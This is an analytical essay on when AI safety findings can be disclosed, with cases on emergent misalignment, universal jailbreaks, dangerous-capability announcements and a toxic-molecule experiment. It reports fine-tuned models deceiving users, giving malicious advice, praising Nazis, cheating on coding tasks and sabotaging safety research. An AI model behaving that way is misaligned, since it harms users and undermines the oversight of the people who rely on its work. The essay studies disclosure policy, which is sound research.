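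## Which AI safety findings can be announced by existence alone

Repeating a finding about how AI models behave can take far fewer resources than building a leading model, because a rival may need only a short round of extra training on an existing model, or just a conversation with one. The months companies took to follow GPT-3 and o1 are therefore a poor guide to how long the method behind such a finding could stay secret.

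Someone who has found a hazard in an AI system can judge what a bare announcement would give away by answering five questions:

1. How likely did capable rivals already think it was? News they expected carries little surprisal and rarely changes their plans.
2. Does one sentence stating the result contain the method? If so, nobody can announce the result and withhold the method.
3. How cheap is it to try? A rival who can test a guess in a day can afford many wrong guesses.
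4. What else does a rival need? Weights, computing power, access to a service or a laboratory may all be harder to get than the idea.
5. Who can act on the bare news? Defenders sometimes need only a warning, and sometimes need the withheld details as much as an attacker does.

One answer can decide the matter regardless of the others, so the answers don't add up to a score. If one sentence contains the method, existence-only disclosure is impossible. If a rival would also need a laboratory that few people have, even a full description may help almost nobody.

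### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a normally well-behaved OpenAI model, by giving it a little extra training on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes it deceiving people, giving malicious advice and praising the Nazis. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

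The finding that training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it bad in general surprised almost everyone. Evans knows of no theory that predicted it, and the people his group asked to guess the result in a small survey didn't expect it. A researcher who had given it a 2 per cent chance would have gained 5.6 bits of information from the news. Even so, the finding couldn't be announced without revealing the method, because stating it tells readers how to repeat it.

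The group could have withheld only its dataset, but later work shows that this would have protected little. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that training on wrong answers in any one of many narrow subjects, including car maintenance, produced the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same researchers also produced it by reinforcement learning. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 27 to 35 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. *Position* (2026), a critique of this line of research, found the effect in about 6 per cent of coherent answers after training on aesthetic preferences, with nothing malicious in the data.

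In the search model, if only one of a rival's ten approaches works, the rival needs 5.5 trials on average to find it. If K of N approaches work, the average is (N + 1)/(K + 1), so it drops to about 1.6 when six of the ten work. Hiding one working dataset therefore hardly slows anyone down when many others would also work.

Betley and colleagues could have revealed less by announcing something vaguer, such as that ordinary-looking training can turn a model malicious. The effect vanished when they removed the security holes from the training code, and mostly vanished when the user in each example had asked for insecure code for a class, so an outsider who tried the wrong variation would have seen little or no effect. But a developer who heard only the vague version wouldn't have known which of its own datasets to worry about.

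Trying the experiment takes little work for someone with a suitable model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the GPT-4o result and then fine-tuned 12 open models, each on 5,400 code examples over 43 training steps. Only two consistently became misaligned, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Evans suggests that weaker models may not understand why the hidden flaws are bad. A rival with a small model might therefore have tested the claim on code, failed and concluded that it was false. But other data can work on smaller models. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter model using risky financial advice.

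Attackers gained little from the discovery, because anyone who can fine-tune a model can already make it malicious by training it on malicious examples. The finding is more useful to someone who can slip examples into another group's training data, since a reviewer might overlook a narrow flaw in them.

Developers gained more, because they can cause the problem by accident. Evans describes follow-up work in which Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat and became misaligned more broadly, and when researchers used it on a real safety project, it tried to sabotage the work. He also says that Anthropic had trained models to answer every request, for internal tests of dangerous capabilities, and that these models turned out somewhat misaligned, which no one had intended.

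The published method also let others look for remedies. OpenAI found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that strengthens as the model becomes misaligned, and proposed using it as an early warning. It also reduced the misalignment score of a model fine-tuned on insecure code to zero with 120 examples of secure code. But when Rao and colleagues made the good and bad training answers similar in length, the apparently rapid repair largely disappeared in their experiments. Schreiber and Goldstein tried stopping the training early. In five of the seven runs where an open model became misaligned, this avoided misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task.

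A developer who knew only that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour would also not know which kind to test for. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

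### Safeguards that someone can break

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and often add filters that block dangerous answers. A jailbreak is a way round these safeguards. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested.

Almost everyone who follows the field would have expected this finding. A reader who had already given it a 99 per cent chance gained only about 0.014 bits of information from the news. The finding also doesn't include a method. Anyone with access to a model can look for a jailbreak, but finding one takes skill, and AISI reported that the expert time needed was rising for some models and kinds of request. A list of the models and subjects that took the least time would help an attacker far more than the general finding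 does.

The news would be more surprising if it concerned one system reputed to be unbreakable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer offers a large reward for breaking a new safeguard, and that after months of failed attempts outsiders put the chance that anyone can do it at 10 per cent. Announcing a success would then convey 3.3 bits of information and give everyone who had stopped trying a reason to start again.

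Governments and businesses can act on the general finding without the techniques, for example by not relying on safeguards alone. The developer needs them, because it can't repair a weakness it can't reproduce. AISI therefore works with developers to improve their safeguards and gives the public a general account. This works for a model that runs on its developer's computers, where a repair protects against every user at once, but nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

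### A model with a dangerous capability

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its framework.

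OpenAI's rating can't have surprised many specialists. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* had treated a model as "High", the level below "Critical", in February, and Reuters reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" for Astra. Neither company's statement explains how to build such a model. A rival developer already expected more capable models, and would still need the computing power, data and staff to train one.

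An attacker who can't train a model can still get past the safeguards on the developer's service, steal the weights, or wait for someone to release a comparable model. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months in AISI's cyber tests, so the wait may be short. This makes the bare news useful to defenders. A bank or a software company can install its overdue security updates without knowing how OpenAI trained Astra, and the lag gives it a rough idea of how long it has to do so.

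The news may also make theft more attractive. Anthropic's sentence identifies well-resourced actors as the people who could benefit, and they can best afford to pay for a theft. This is an attention hazard, but probably a modest one, because spies would already expect a leading AI company to have something worth stealing.

A developer that assesses each announcement separately can miss what people will learn from several together. Attackers learn from a capability statement that a service contains something valuable, and from AISI's report that experts have broken the safeguards of every system they tested. Together, the two give an attacker a better reason to look for a jailbreak than either does alone.

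### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery program

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues, describes an experiment with a program for finding new medicines. The program normally rejected molecules that it predicted would be toxic. While preparing for a conference on chemical and biological threats, the team made it favour them instead. It proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including known nerve agents that were not in its training data. The team published the idea but withheld the molecules, and made none of them.

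The team had designed drugs by computer for years, but wrote that they had never thought of this before. Like Galileo, they had overlooked the idea without ever doubting that it could be done. Other chemists with similar software could have had the idea just as easily, so the announcement mainly drew their attention to it. This is another case in which stating the result also reveals the method, so a specialist who hears it can produce a similar list without seeing the original.

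But the list is only a small part of what an attacker needs. Predictions can be wrong, and an attacker would still have to find a molecule that a chemist can make, obtain ingredients that many governments control, and have the skill to survive making it. Known nerve agents were already in the literature, so attackers did not need a computer to suggest a poison.

Withholding the molecules still made sense because it kept them from people who couldn't run the software and hardly hindered defenders. A company can restrict access to its own drug-design program without seeing them, whereas the health laboratories in the bird-flu case needed the withheld details.

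| | Emergent misalignment | Breakable safeguards | Dangerous capability | Toxic molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did capable rivals expect it? | No | Yes, almost all of them | Largely | Few had thought about it |
| Does one sentence contain the method? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Is it cheap to try? | Yes | It takes expert time | No, if a rival must train a model | Yes on a computer, no in a laboratory |
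| What else is needed? | A suitable model and a way to fine-tune it | Access to the model | The weights, or access and a jailbreak | Ingredients, equipment and chemical skill |
| Who can act on the bare news? | Developers, but they need details to do much | Governments and businesses; the developer needs the method | Organisations that can strengthen their security | Companies that can restrict their software |
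| Disclosure that fits the answers | Full publication | A public summary, with the method for the developer | A public statement that outsiders have checked | The idea, without the molecules |

### The case for publishing everything

Supporters of open publication often draw on the history of computer security, where companies long tried to protect weak products by hiding how they worked. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) uses that history to argue that systems become more robust when independent researchers can study them, and that ignoring those researchers won't stop them. It also reports that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage searching for flaws, and that some researchers have been told to redact their findings.

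Open publication also lets others correct a finding. Schreiber and Goldstein noticed that Betley's group had chosen its eight main test questions after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. The model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on those questions, but only 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions the group had chosen in advance. If the group had announced only the effect and its size, developers might have planned around a figure more than three times too high.

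The main objection is that attackers can also read published findings, and defenders don't always have a fix. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts that broad access to AI may speed up the discovery of countermeasures and that restrictions concentrate power. But it warns that for some risks, such as biological ones, the balance between attack and defence may not favour openness. A developer can stop a bad training run early, but nobody can make the human body resistant to a new poison. Gidney's conclusion that Google should have published its quantum circuits is limited in a similar way, because it concerned circuits that no machine could run yet.

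### The case for announcing and withholding

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of conduct with four levels of disclosure. Researchers can publish everything, publish with the dangerous parts removed, share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders, or delay its release. The last option is a formal version of existence-only disclosure, in which researchers "publish existence and rationale now" and release the rest once the risk has fallen or someone has found a defence.

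Navaie compares this to the way drug companies publish their trial plans and the harmful side effects they find, but not how they make the drug. Outsiders can judge the evidence without being able to copy the product. The comparison fits a jailbreak fairly well, because a team can explain how it chose its test requests and counted successes without revealing the technique. It fits emergent misalignment badly, because a proper account of the experiment would have to describe the training.

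Outsiders also find such claims hard to check, and the people who make them often have an interest in the answer. A company may exaggerate a capability to impress investors or play it down to avoid regulation. Google tried to solve this problem with a zero-knowledge proof, but its checking program at first accepted a forgery. Such a proof would be even harder to produce for most findings about behaviour, because no simple program can decide whether a model is misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein had a language model score the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately well with another model's on 100 examples.

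The alternative is to let a few trusted people see the withheld material, which isn't common yet. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Because he coded so few papers, and did so alone, the true share could be as high as 28 per cent. The result also counts against the assumption that open publication automatically leads to checking.

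Navaie wants a committee to approve each decision to withhold something. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert, although a company's own safety team could replace that expert for less serious claims. The members would write down:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible and how serious the harm is
- whether redaction or restricted access would reduce it
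- which level of disclosure they chose
- when someone should reconsider the decision

They would sign a public log, and a critic could force a second review by a new committee, at least half of whose members had no part in the first decision. This would make it harder for researchers to call a result dangerous just to avoid scrutiny. But the log would list the categories of material withheld, and for some findings the category alone reveals most of the result. An entry such as "training data, narrow and apparently harmless" would have revealed much of the emergent misalignment finding.

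Researchers who withhold a method don't necessarily make up for it by giving defenders more help. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Half withheld their code or prompts. Only four of those 27 papers offered specific countermeasures, such as reporting the flaw or giving defenders advice about language models, the same number as among the 27 that released their material. If general security advice also counts, the totals were seven for the papers that withheld material and eleven for those that released it, though these numbers are small.

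### Keeping even the existence private

If an announcement gives away most of the secret, a discoverer might prefer to say nothing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that worked on the theory of safe AI, adopted a policy close to this in 2018. In MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), its director Nate Soares called the institute's research "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction to the dangers of publication that Axios had seen.

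Danger was only one of MIRI's reasons for keeping research private. Soares worried that a better theory of how to direct a powerful AI might also help people build one, and he thought it very hard to predict which ideas would do so. He also thought MIRI's half-finished ideas were of little use to outsiders, and that explaining them took time from research. Researchers had told him they could think more freely in closed meetings, because they could pursue an idea without first working out whether it was safe to publish.

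The same post announced that MIRI had promising new lines of research, described their general themes, and mentioned the programming language MIRI used for much of the work, but withheld the technical details. So MIRI made an existence-only disclosure of a research programme and kept the individual results private.

Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and that keeping secrets would itself be a burden. He also recognised that the longer MIRI waited to release a result, the more likely someone else was to find it independently.

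The policy's later history is weak evidence about whether secrecy works, because outsiders can't tell whether MIRI's private research produced any dangerous results. If it didn't, the policy had little to protect. MIRI explained in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the private research had gone more slowly than hoped and that it was moving away from that work. By 2024 it had turned towards policy and public outreach (*MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*), a reversal from 2018, when Soares insisted that MIRI's research was not a form of outreach.

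Conjecture, a London AI safety company, published a stricter policy in July 2022. Its head, Connor Leahy, had co-founded EleutherAI, which defended releasing a large model by arguing that the only secret had been that GPT-3 was feasible. Conjecture had a similar concern about revealing that a result exists, but drew the opposite conclusion, that it should hide its most sensitive projects altogether.

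Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sorts projects into secret, private and public ones. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. The policy's examples of dangerous information include a new technique for training models faster and the mere fact that Conjecture is interested in a technique that anyone can already read about. The second example is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, since outsiders might infer that the technique is worth trying. Employees may say that they work on secret projects but nothing more, and if someone asks directly, they should admit that they are following a policy of hiding information.

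The company justified the lists by calculating that if each of 30 people has a 99 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^30, or 74 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is 21 per cent. The calculation leaves out independent discovery. If outsiders have, say, a 20 per cent chance of finding the result each year, the chance that even the more reliable group still has it to itself after three years is 0.74 × 0.8³, or 38 per cent.

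Conjecture's rules cover only information that could speed up the development of advanced AI, so they would not clearly apply to a jailbreak or a new kind of misalignment. They are much more detailed about who may know a secret than about how to decide whether an idea is dangerous, which they leave largely to the project leader and a coordinator. Conjecture still had the policy on its website in August 2026, but there seems to be no public account of how well it has worked.

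The strongest reason against total silence is that it leaves defenders uninformed. If Betley's group had said nothing about emergent misalignment, other developers might have kept producing it by accident without knowing what to look for. Silence does protect a result that nobody else is likely to find and nobody can prepare for. But a discoverer will find it hard to judge either condition alone, and has to tell someone to get a second opinion.

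### Telling defenders first

Another approach is to tell only the people who can build a defence at first, and everyone else later. Kaminsky did this with the DNS flaw. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) records support for a similar system among workshop participants, who wanted to share general insights widely and keep detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Some suggested that the amount of detail an organisation receives should depend on its security clearance and legal role. Participants also wanted legal protection for people who report a danger, because otherwise a company may have good reason to suppress what it has found.

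*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) recommends much the same for work on whether AI systems could be conscious. It says research organisations should share what they learn as much as possible, but give sufficiently sensitive information only to vetted experts and authorities. They should take particular care when a system has capabilities that would tempt others to copy and misuse it.

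This is the natural choice for a jailbreak, since only the developer needs the method. It also suits a training flaw that several companies share, provided that they can correct it within weeks. But if one AI company discovers that a certain kind of training produces a dangerous capability, its competitors need to know so that they can test for it, and they are also best able to reproduce it. A government institute can sometimes run the tests for them and tell each company only what concerns its own model.

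Someone also has to run the system. The bird-flu board changed its advice partly because nobody could set up a secure way to share the withheld details in time. An AI institute with existing links to developers is better placed, but it can't easily reach the thousands of people who fine-tune open models on their own computers. Every extra recipient also makes a leak more likely.

A time limit eases these problems if the discoverer bases it on how quickly others could catch up. For a cyber capability, the lag of open-weight models behind the frontier suggests a rough limit of a few months. Many laboratories could have quickly run the emergent misalignment experiment once they had the idea, so a long private warning would have been hard to justify.
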